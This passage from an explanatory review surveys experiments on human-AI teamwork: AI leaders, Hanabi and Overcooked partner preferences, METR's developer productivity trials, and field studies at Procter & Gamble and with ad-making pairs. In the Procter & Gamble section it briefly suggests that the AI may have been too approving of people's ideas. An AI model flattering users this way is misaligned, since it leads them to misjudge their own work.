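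Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after accounting for hard skills. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

Weidmann and colleagues also looked at how the better leaders communicated. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a leader's contribution was for each additional standard deviation of a given behaviour.

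| Behaviour with human followers | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Questions asked | 0.13 |
| Conversational turns | 0.20 |
| Saying "we" and "us" | 0.17 |
| Positive emotion | 0.25 |

Talking more gets people nominated as leaders, but it had little relation to making a group perform better. The data don't rule out a modest benefit of up to about 0.2, but the estimate for the number of words was slightly negative when the researchers considered all five behaviours together.

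The GPT-4 agent in the survival teams often said "we", as good leaders did, but this doesn't show that it led well. The link between saying "we" and good leadership is a correlation, and leaders may say "we" because their group is already working together. Training an AI to say it would copy a sign of good leadership and might not help the team.

### Applying the method to an AI

Weidmann and colleagues used AI agents as followers but not as leaders. Each human leader also led six groups of GPT-4o agents, and leaders who did well with the agents tended to do well with people (a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement error).

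To measure an AI leader's contribution, researchers would assign the AI to many randomly composed groups of people and assign human leaders to other groups with the same puzzles. The AI's contribution would be the difference between its groups' scores and those of an average human leader. Six groups would be too few to judge a single system, because a rough calculation from the published effects suggests that its estimated contribution would be uncertain by about 0.6 standard deviations either way. Sixty groups would cut this to about 0.2. A human could hardly lead 60 groups without getting tired or better at the puzzles, but an AI could start each one afresh if its developer didn't update it halfway through.

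Adjusting for hard skills would be more difficult with an AI leader. The adjustment works for people because human leaders differ moderately in typing speed and puzzle-solving, so researchers can estimate how much each skill helps a group. An AI types faster than any of these leaders, and researchers can't estimate from the human data how much that speed would help. One solution is to slow the AI to a human pace. Another is to give some human leaders the same AI as a private adviser, which would show whether a group gains from having the AI lead or merely from having its answers.

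An AI teammate usually has no formal authority, so researchers would also need a version of the experiment without an appointed leader. They could randomly assign either an AI or a person to one position on each team, let all the members talk to each other, and, before revealing the score, ask them who led. They should also vary how much the AI talks. This could show whether talking more makes people see the AI as a leader and whether it improves the team's results.

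The test with AI followers cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the test with human followers, and the two matched closely when the leaders were human. They might not match for an AI leader, because AI followers might cooperate with it in ways that people would not, for instance by reading every word of its messages.

Benchmarks have a similar limitation. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores AI agents on behaviour such as taking initiative, handling conflict and taking over a task. Some agents fail by never mentioning an obvious problem, such as a teammate who quietly needs help. An agent that speaks up will get a better score, but researchers would still need to test it with human teams to find out whether those teams do better work as a result.

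## Do people prefer the AI teammates with which they score best?

An AI's score is much easier to measure than the experience of working with it, so developers usually train it for the score and assume that people will like the result. Researchers have tested this assumption in games, where one person can play with several AIs and choose between them. People usually prefer a partner that helps them score much higher. When the scores are close, they choose for other reasons, such as whether they can follow what the partner is doing and whether it leaves them anything to do.

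### A game with almost no talking

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five fireworks, one per colour, by playing cards numbered 1 to 5 in order. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so you can see your teammates' cards but not your own. On your turn you play a card, discard one, or spend a token from a small shared supply to give a hint. When you give a hint, you can only name one colour or number and point out all the cards that match it in one teammate's hand. Each correctly played card scores a point, up to 25, and the third incorrectly played card ends the game.

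Good players read more into a hint than it literally contains. If your partner points out a single red card, you may conclude that you should play it now, because otherwise the hint would have wasted a token. This works only if your partner follows the same convention. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, included some AIs that had learned by "self-play", practising with copies of themselves. Without shared conventions, pairs of these AIs from separate training runs scored barely more than zero.

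Hanabi is useful for studying preferences because it limits communication. The AI has no voice, face or writing style to affect players' opinions, whereas one agent in the five-week classroom study annoyed people with its exclamation marks. Hanabi players can judge the AI only by its moves and the score, so if the score determines people's preferences in any setting, it should do so in this game.

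In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and other researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an experiment in which 29 people, most of whom considered themselves Hanabi experts, played with two AIs without knowing which was which. One followed rules that a programmer had written. The other had learned the game by trial and error and had set a record for play with an unfamiliar AI partner.

Players' scores with the rule-based AI and the learned AI did not differ reliably, but all 29 players preferred the rule-based one. One player thought that the rule-based AI was dumb but workable, and that the learned AI knew the rules but didn't play like part of a team. Another found the learned AI's play so stressful that it gave them a headache. Self-described experts were more likely to give up on the learned AI.

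This result shows that something besides the score matters to people. It doesn't show that they ignore the score, because the scores differed little. The result also comes from only one AI of each kind. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that rule-based Hanabi AIs had a reputation as better teammates, and that programmers design them around human conventions. The best of these AIs averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of humans on a Hanabi website averaged 17. The people in the 2021 experiment may therefore have liked a familiar style of play rather than disliked learned AIs in general.

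### Ratings from 241 players

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight AIs and 241 people. Each person played four games with one randomly chosen AI and then four with another. The first game with each AI was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged in the other games, so they had a reason to care about the score.

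After each set of four games, participants rated the AI on six statements about qualities such as teamwork, trust and predictability. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. They also had the AIs play thousands of games with each other, to see whether anything about an AI's play predicted how people rated it.

The table shows some of the correlations with the teamwork rating. The second column excludes RandomBot, one of the eight AIs, which picks legal moves at random.

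| | All eight AIs | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the games with that person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself (self-play) | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AIs | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely its moves and its partner's are linked | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
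| Playing a card it knows won't fit | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The score accounts for about 12% of the variation in teamwork ratings (the correlation squared, 0.35 × 0.35), or 4% without RandomBot (0.20 × 0.20). With RandomBot excluded, teams that scored 10 points higher (out of 25) rated their AI only about 2 points higher (out of 35).

RandomBot scores about 1 point with a copy of itself, while the other seven score more than 20. Including it mainly shows that people can tell a broken teammate from a working one. The second column is more relevant for choosing between AIs that can play.

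Siu and colleagues highlight the surprising result that an AI's scores with other AIs predict people's ratings better than its scores with the people themselves. For self-play, this is true only if RandomBot is included. Without it, the correlation with people's ratings is 0.17 for self-play scores and 0.20 for scores with people. They also point to an AI's score with separately trained versions of itself, which has a correlation of 0.23 without RandomBot. But that figure covers a different set of AIs, because rule-based AIs have no such versions. The differences between the three correlations are also too small to mean much.

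One extreme case, RandomBot, makes the last row of the table misleading. With RandomBot included, AIs that more often played a card they knew wouldn't fit received better ratings, though it is hard to believe that anybody wants this from a partner. The relation disappears without RandomBot, which has the worst ratings and loses so quickly that it rarely gets the chance to make this mistake.

The measures from games between AIs also have only one value per AI, the same for everyone who played with it, so the correlations in the second column compare just seven AIs. Because these AIs differ in many ways at once, the correlations can't show whether people like varied moves or something else about the AIs that make them.

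The evidence that score and rating are only weakly linked is stronger. But no other measure correlated strongly with ratings either, and the best one in the second column accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, since unreliable ratings weaken any correlation and three games of cards involve a lot of luck. A sensible player wouldn't blame a partner for bad cards, so ratings probably wouldn't follow the score closely even if everyone wanted to win.

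The study also shows that a learned AI can be both a strong player and a popular partner, which corrects a possible misreading of the 2021 result. Three AIs trained by "off-belief learning" received some of the highest ratings. This method starts with an AI that relies only on what the cards and hints literally show, which discourages private codes. One of the three also had the highest self-play score of all eight AIs, at 24.2 out of 25.

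The 2025 results are harder to reconcile with the 2021 experiment for the two AIs that both studies used. In 2021, all 29 players preferred the rule-based AI, but in 2025 the two received similar teamwork ratings. This may be partly because the 2021 players compared the two directly, while only about nine people in 2025 would have met both, given the 28 possible pairs of AIs. Differences in expertise may also matter, since the 2025 participants came mostly from a university's general pool of volunteers.

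### Moves that look like mistakes

In game theory, a move is "dominated" if another move would be better whatever the other players do. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds in Hanabi. The first is discarding a card that the AI knows it can play. For example, if the red 1 and 2 are on the table and the AI knows from hints that it holds the red 3, discarding that card gives up a certain point. The second is playing a card that the AI knows won't fit, which brings the team closer to losing the game.

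The researchers added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" to find out which moves bothered people. They deliberately didn't define "questionable", and told participants that pressing the button would not change the AI's behaviour. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the AI had discarded a card that its information showed it could play. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, its information showed that the card wouldn't fit.

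In games between AIs, these moves made up about 1% or less of all moves, apart from RandomBot's discards, so they drew far more than their share of complaints. But the right baseline is their frequency in games with people, which could be higher. Most of the complaints, including 87% of those after a discard, were about something else. Players may have objected to reasonable moves that they couldn't understand.

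Siu and colleagues also calculate that each percentage-point increase in how often an AI makes the discarding mistake lowers its teamwork rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. This goes beyond their data, because the seven non-random AIs made the mistake in only 0% to 0.5% of moves. RandomBot made it in about 4% of moves. At 9 points per percentage point, its rating would have to be about 37 points below that of an AI that never made the mistake, but the scale spans only 35 points. Including RandomBot in the calculation reduces the drop to about 2.5 points per percentage point.

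Apart from RandomBot, the two AIs that made this mistake most often were also the only two rule-based ones among the seven, so their ratings could reflect any of the other differences between rule-based and learned AIs. Two learned AIs with low ratings played known misfits in 1.2% of moves, and Siu and colleagues suggest that this may explain those ratings. But two of the popular off-belief AIs did so almost as often, in 1.0% of moves.

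It is still plausible that people dislike apparent blunders, and so might dislike an AI that makes brilliant but strange moves. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first took one of its best moves for a mistake. That did AlphaGo no harm as an opponent, but a person who misreads an AI partner's move in Hanabi may respond with a real mistake. Ross Allen, who worked on both Hanabi studies, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that people might trust the same AI if it could explain its moves afterwards. But unless the explanations helped them predict its next move, people might like the AI more without playing any better with it.

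### Partners that leave people something to do

In a faster game, people turned down an AI whose skill was obvious. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 287 Americans to collect points with an AI by catching targets that drifted across a circular field. A target disappeared when either of them caught it. The screen showed individual and team scores, and the stated goal was a high team score. Unlike the Hanabi players, participants received a fixed payment.

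Each person played with two of five AIs and chose a favourite, once with at most 5 targets on the field and once with up to 15. The table shows how often people chose each AI over the alternative.

| AI | How it behaves | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the best targets, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is heading for | 65% | 62% |
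| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant AI scored more points than any other AI, while the people playing with it scored the fewest. When there were few targets, its teams had the highest combined score, closely followed by Omit's teams. When there were many, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not reliable. So people who chose Omit over Ignorant gave up few points or none, and gained a partner that stayed out of their way.

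Mayer and colleagues then examined what predicted people's choices. Neither the person's score nor the AI's had a clear effect, but people preferred AIs whose score was close to their own. They minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided AIs that took targets they were already chasing. The researchers conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution and dislike inequality.

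The results for the Delay AI give some reason to doubt that people objected to unequal scores themselves. Delay paused to bring its score closer to the person's, and when there were few targets, people scored more with it than with any other AI. Yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit in that setting chose Omit. Only about 29 people made each comparison, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, if people wanted equal scores, more of them should have chosen Delay. They may have objected mainly to interference, and unequal scores may have been a sign of it.

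Even when a partner stayed out of the way, players evidently noticed whether its strategy made sense. Bottom-Feeder was popular when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the person and picked up the rest. When there were many targets, chasing low-value ones wasted time, and Bottom-Feeder's share of choices fell from 67% to 44%.

Participants' ratings of the AIs predicted their choices with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 62% for scores and other measures of play and 50% for guessing. The ratings probably capture something that the scores miss, but they included how much fun each AI was to play with, and someone who has just called one partner more fun is unlikely to choose the other. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, perceived warmth and competence predicted people's preferences far better than performance did. That comparison also calls for caution, because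 good performance may be part of what makes robots seem competent.

### Control over the AI's behaviour

If people dislike AIs that get in their way, one remedy is to let players tell the AI what to do. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied this with Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs cook onion soup and deliver it to customers. They trained an AI whose habits a player could adjust, for example by encouraging it to put onions in the pot and discouraging it from delivering dishes.

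In their first experiment, which hid the controls, 59 people compared this AI with one trained by ordinary self-play. The adjustable AI had practised with partners with many different habits. Teams with it delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the adjustable AI and received a bonus for each dish. They could change the settings of one version. The second had fixed settings that they could see, and the third had hidden settings. After each round, they rated the AI on a 21-step scale.

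At the same score, people rated the AI they could control 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. Each additional dish raised both ratings by about 1.25 steps. Having control thus raised ratings about as much as one extra dish, or slightly more, so it could offset a small shortfall in score.

People may reasonably call one partner more effective than another even when the team delivers the same number of dishes with each. They may think of an effective partner as one that does what they ask, because they can then plan around it. They also gave lower ratings when the AI seemed to ignore its settings, and the drop was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves.

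Players could choose their partner for the last round, and most favoured the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one of the AI's two jobs and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a sign that people value a predictable partner above a higher score. But the players had tried only a few settings, so they may not have known which would score best, and dividing up the jobs would then be a sensible guess. Showing players the average score for each setting before they chose would help to show whether they preferred predictability or lacked information.

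### When the best-scoring partner is also the favourite

In other experiments, people's preferences have clearly matched their scores. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played a cooperative game with three AIs. They averaged 476 points with one AI, and 370 and 356 with the other two. The highest-scoring AI was the first choice of 48 people (73%).

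Ratings don't always reflect differences in team scores. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, teams scored significantly more with a new AI than with either of two alternatives. However, its ratings for trustworthiness and ease of coordination were significantly higher than those of only one alternative.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tested an AI that had learned to recognise how its teammates were working together and steer them towards patterns that had scored well in training. Thirty people played Overcooked with it and with two other AIs, 10 of them as the only human and 20 in pairs. Teams with the new AI reliably outscored both alternatives in one of three kitchens for each team size. With one human, they scored 251 points, compared with 217 and 174. With two, they scored 479, compared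 with 435 and 423.

People also generally rated the steering AI favourably, but Sheng and Paleja report no significance tests for these ratings. Each rating covered all three kitchens, so one can't check whether people liked the AI best where it helped most. In the teams with two humans, people still trusted their human teammate more than any of the AIs.

*Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (Westby, Radke and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the same feature of an AI affected both trust and results. Twenty teams, 69 people in all, met on video calls and had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice called the AI Puzzle Master gave each team six clues, which were correct for half the teams and misleading for the other half. The voice sounded human for some teams and robotic for others.

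People could evidently tell a useful adviser from a harmful one. Correct clues raised trust by 12 to 16 points on a scale from 6 to 30, depending on the voice. After 30 minutes, teams with correct clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones (P = 0.015). The kind of voice had no clear effect on trust or progress.

By the end of the task, the difference in milestones was no longer statistically significant. Westby and colleagues suggest that teams with misleading clues eventually saw through them and caught up. Some teams may have done so, but the estimated gap shrank only from 1.4 milestones to 1.2, while the results became more variable. Twenty teams are too few to tell whether those with misleading clues caught up. The experiment also had no teams without an AI, so the apparent benefit of correct clues may partly reflect harm from misleading ones.

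The evidence from chess is weaker. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 members of a chess club each play one game with an AI partner. On each turn, either the person or the AI chose which type of piece to move, and the other chose the move. The 13 players who won gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the 8 who lost or drew gave it 2.44. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.117). Winners also felt more cohesion with the AI (P = 0.025), but that was one of four ratings, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would raise the P value to 0.10.

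Even if winners did trust the AI more, winning might not be the reason. The AI always played at the level of an average club player, while each person faced an opponent of about their own skill. The AI was much better than a beginner's opponent, so it helped beginners a lot, but it was a liability for experts. The people it helped most were probably more likely to win, and they also had more reason to trust it.

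People's preferences matched the scores most clearly when the differences were large or the AI did something plainly useful or harmful. It is easy to see the benefit of a partner that adds 100 points to a score of 370. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment and the choice between Omit and Ignorant, the scores were close, so other reasons could influence which partner people preferred. These cases do not show that people would give up a large gain in score for a partner they liked better.

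### Credit for the team but not its adviser

A good result can make people think better of their team without changing what they think of the AI. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), teams of three disposed of bombs in a version of the game Minecraft. Each bomb needed coloured tools in the right order, and nobody could carry all three colours, so the members had to help each other. An AI adviser, with no hidden person behind it, watched and sent advice about teamwork, such as to share information or help a colleague.

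The data cover 1,095 missions by 276 people, many of whom played repeatedly. Teams with higher scores were more satisfied with their planning and more confident in their abilities. But their scores had no clear influence on how they rated the adviser, not even on whether they thought its recommendations had improved their score.

The researchers suggest that people may not have seen the adviser as part of the team, and so gave it neither credit nor blame. This may be partly because its advice appeared in a text box and people could respond only by choosing from prepared answers.

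Another possibility is that people judged the adviser correctly. The advisers made no large difference to performance overall, and there was no clear sign that teams did better with them than human-only teams would have. If advice makes little difference, teams have no reason to credit the adviser for a win or blame it for a loss, and ratings unrelated to the score would be better calibrated than ratings that rose and fell with it.

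Teams whose members had more experience with games, or scored higher on tests of social skill, tended to rate the adviser more highly. This could mean that they made better use of the advice, or just that they were more generous in their ratings. Randomly giving some teams useful advice and others useless advice, as in the treasure puzzle, would show whether such teams are better at telling the two apart.

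### Is a good experience a result in its own right?

McDonald and Gonzalez argue that the score alone is too narrow a standard for judging teams of people and AI. Researchers usually use "complementarity" to mean that people and AI achieve more together than either could alone. McDonald and Gonzalez would also count whether people enjoy the work and can do it the way they prefer. They point out that AI-only teams already outperform mixed teams at some tasks. If only the score mattered, there would be no reason to include people in those tasks, but people may still want to take part, especially when little is at stake.

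This is convincing for a game. People play Hanabi for pleasure, so a partner that adds a point but gives them a headache makes the evening worse. It also applies to some extent at work, where people spend much of their lives. An employee whose AI teammate takes over all the interesting parts of the job has lost something, even if the team's output rises.

A separate, practical argument is that experience matters because it affects later results. The Hanabi experts who gave up on the learned AI could no longer benefit from its skill. People may achieve more over a year with an AI that scores slightly lower but that they are willing to use. This argument depends on evidence that people who like an AI keep using it and do well with it. Ratings given after a few short games provide little such evidence.

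The case for considering how people feel about working with an AI is weaker when a poor result harms someone else. A patient doesn't benefit from a surgeon enjoying work with an AI if the operation goes worse. Members of a team can also want different things. One person's control over an AI may make it less useful to a colleague, and Sheng and Paleja warn that an AI that steers a team could promote efficient habits that some members don't want.

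People might also enjoy working with an AI because they mistakenly think it is helping, and some would change their minds if they saw the score they could have had. It is reasonable to count their enjoyment as a benefit, but not as evidence that the AI helped.

Researchers could measure how much performance people would knowingly give up for a better experience. Overcooked players could choose between an AI they control and one they don't, after seeing the average number of dishes made with each. They would earn a bonus for every dish. By gradually widening the gap between the two averages, researchers could find the point at which most players switch to the higher-scoring AI. The rating data suggest a gap of about one dish, but people may be less willing to give up dishes for control when they lose their own bonus, and more willing when somebody else bears the loss.

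## Can people inside a team tell whether the AI is improving its results?

It is hard for team members to judge whether an AI is helping, even if they enjoy working with it, because they can't see how they would have done without it.

In this invented example, a human-AI team and many human-only teams each do the same kind of task once a week for three weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
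| Human-AI team | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Average human-only team | 52 | 62 | 70 |
| Gap | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Members of the human-AI team see only their own scores, shown in the first row. Those scores have risen by 10 points with the AI on the team, so the members may well rate it as more helpful each week. Over the same period, the human-only teams have gained 18 points, and their lead has grown from 2 points to 10.

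If the AI's effect is the team's score minus the counterfactual score, any change in the team's score has two parts:

change in score = change in counterfactual + change in the AI's effect

The 10-point gain combines the 18 points that human-only teams gained with an 8-point decline in the AI's effect. Members see the total but can't separate the two parts. They would have seen the same total if human-only teams had gained only 2 points and the AI's effect had improved by 8. Rising ratings would be just as natural in either case, so they don't show which one happened.

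But the members may not be comparing the AI with a human teammate. Suppose that the same people, with nobody in the AI's place, would have scored 40, 44 and 47. The AI then adds 10 points, then 11, then 13, so someone who rates it as more helpful each week is right. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that rating as evidence that the AI is better than a human teammate.

### Developers who thought they were faster

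Few studies measure both an AI's effect and what people believe that effect to be. The best known is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its participants used AI tools individually rather than working in teams with an AI teammate, but the trial is still a good test of self-assessment because they knew their work well and did some of it with AI and some without.

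Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

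| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their jobs took, even though they had recorded those times themselves. They could still tell long jobs from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

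Developers have trouble judging AI's effect on their own work partly because they can't do the same task for the first time both with and without it. Each developer in the trial did about 15 tasks, which varied a lot in length. A rough calculation from the trial's published margin of error suggests that an estimate based on 15 tasks could be off by a factor of nearly two in either direction. Even a developer who studied their own records carefully could not have told a 19% slowdown from a 20% speedup.

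This explains why the developers didn't discover their mistake, but not why they made it. Their average estimate was about 40 percentage points too optimistic. If their errors had been random, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and averaging over 16 people would have removed much of the error. The average estimate was also close to what they had forecast before they started.

The slowdown may be out of date. Becker and colleagues found evidence that it was partly due to the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them, and AI tools have improved since. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original study and 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain, and the data are compatible with AI making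 either group up to 9% slower.

METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

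A developer who said in early 2025 that AI saved a fifth of their time may therefore have been right to say the same a year later, without having become any better at judging how much time it saved.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said AI let them do tasks three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable AI had made their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

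### Costs that fall on teammates

In a team, one person's faster work can mean more work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' output continued to grow, but the time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

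A developer who says that AI is helping may be thinking of the code they finished, and not of the time a colleague will spend checking it. Both may describe their own work accurately, but neither sees the AI's overall effect on the team's work.

The Faros data don't show that the teams were worse off overall. A harm that starts small can grow quickly and still be smaller than the benefit. AI use also wasn't assigned at random, so some of the extra bugs may have other causes, such as pressure to release software faster.

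### Better work and lower expectations

People can also become less confident while their work improves. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026, studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Expert evaluators graded the ideas without knowing who had used AI.

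The table compares the four groups. Quality and positive emotions are in standard deviations above the level of people working alone without AI.

| | Quality | Solutions in the top 10% | Rise in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 0.64 |

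People who used AI produced better solutions than people who worked alone without it, and they felt more enthusiastic, energetic and excited. But they were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%.

Participants were asked about their rank, so their answers may not show whether they noticed the AI's help. The researchers hadn't told them that some people were working without AI. Someone who assumed that everyone had the same AI would have no reason to expect a higher rank, however much it had improved their work. For people working alone, AI also made no reliable difference to their chance of reaching the top 10%. It would have been more informative to ask participants how good their solution would have been without the AI.

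People working with AI seemed to find it harder to tell which of their own ideas was best. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The study suggests that the AI may have been too approving, or that people think less deeply about ideas they didn't come up with themselves. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because the five they chose from were better.

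The experiment didn't settle whether two people do better with AI than without it, which is what a team would most want to know. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.24). The researchers had 126 pairs with AI, 115 without it and several evaluators for each solution. If they couldn't tell whether AI improved the average pair's work, the two people in a single pair had little hope of doing so.

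Even the clearer differences need careful interpretation, because solutions from individuals with AI were about 890 words long, compared with 380 for individuals without it. The evaluators could have guessed from the length which solutions used AI, or mistaken length for thoroughness.

### Pairs that made advertisements

The AI at Procter & Gamble answered prompts, so it was closer to a tool than a teammate. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an agent that shared a workspace with one person and could send messages, rewrite text and choose images without waiting for a request. They randomly assigned 1,258 people to work with this agent and 976 to work with another person. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank. Other people then rated the ads, and Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of them on the social network X.

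| | Human-AI pairs compared with human pairs |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Ads per pair | 24% fewer |
| Quality of text (1 to 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Quality of images (1 to 7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Click-through rate and cost per click | no significant difference |

Whether the agent improved results depends on which measure is used. People paired with the agent could see how many ads they had made, but they couldn't compare their output with that of a human pair and didn't know how many people would click on the ads.

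The first row shows about 50% more ads per person in human-AI pairs, but the agent may not have caused the difference. Human-AI pairs made about 5.8 ads, all counted towards one person, while human pairs made about 7.6, or 3.8 each. If someone working alone would also have made 5.8, the agent would have added nothing to the number. No participants worked alone, and Ju and Aral acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate what the agent added. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad before submitting it, which may have slowed them down.

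A second paper on the same human-AI pairs, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), comes closer to comparing results with people's own impressions. Ju and Aral randomly varied the agent's instructions to make it more or less conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, open or neurotic. After the task, participants answered 35 questions about the teamwork, including communication, effort and mutual support.

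Some combinations of human and AI personality led to worse ads. The largest effect, 0.39 standard deviations, was for extraverted people working with a conscientious agent. But no combination had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork. Conscientious and agreeable people rated the teamwork more highly, but different traits were associated with the quality of the ad text. More open people produced better text, and more extraverted people produced worse text.

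So a pairing could lower the quality of the ads without clearly lowering people's opinion of the teamwork. But the teamwork measure was less sensitive. Each ad had at least three outside ratings, while each participant had only one questionnaire to fill in, and about 15% didn't complete it. Effects on teamwork of up to 0.2 standard deviations could have gone undetected. People also rated how they had worked with the agent, not how good their ads were, and a team can work well together but still produce a bad ad.

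### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Whether AI seems to improve a team's results can depend on what the team is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. As Ju and Aral note, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone. But they did worse on average than the better of the two, human or AI, would have done alone. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the human was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

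A doctor who makes fewer mistakes with an AI can truthfully say that it helps, even if the AI alone would have made fewer than the two together. To notice this, the doctor would need to know how the AI performs alone, which people who use an AI as an adviser rarely see.

Berger and colleagues replied in 2026 that short studies give people no chance to learn. The objection is reasonable, since someone new to an AI can hardly know when to overrule it, but more time helps only if people also find out where they went wrong. Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and the spacecraft teams with Alice were still behind after three sessions. A fair test of the objection would be to follow people for months and tell only some of them how they and the AI would each have done alone.

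### Why people overestimate the benefit

One likely reason is that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Becker and colleagues analysed screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they read a lot of code they never used. But some said the work took less effort, and time spent reading and waiting may well seem to pass faster than time spent thinking hard.

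The trial did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by asking developers to rate the effort of each task and, before looking at the clock, to guess how long it took. If effort is the cause, developers should underestimate the time most on the tasks that felt easiest.

Fluent output may add to the illusion. An AI can fill a page in seconds, so people see progress at once, but they find and fix its mistakes later, a few at a time. Looking back on the day, they may remember how quickly the page appeared and forget the time they spent correcting it.

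AI also changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project. AI saves a lot of time compared with building the same dashboard by hand, but without AI the researcher probably wouldn't have built it. This may be why the survey's respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

People can also mistake agreement for new evidence. Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes a November 2026 study by Dingwen Kong and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They built a mathematical framework to predict when an AI's advice will help or harm a person's decisions. One bias it includes is "correlation neglect", in which people don't realise how much the AI's information overlaps with their own and so count the same evidence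 twice.

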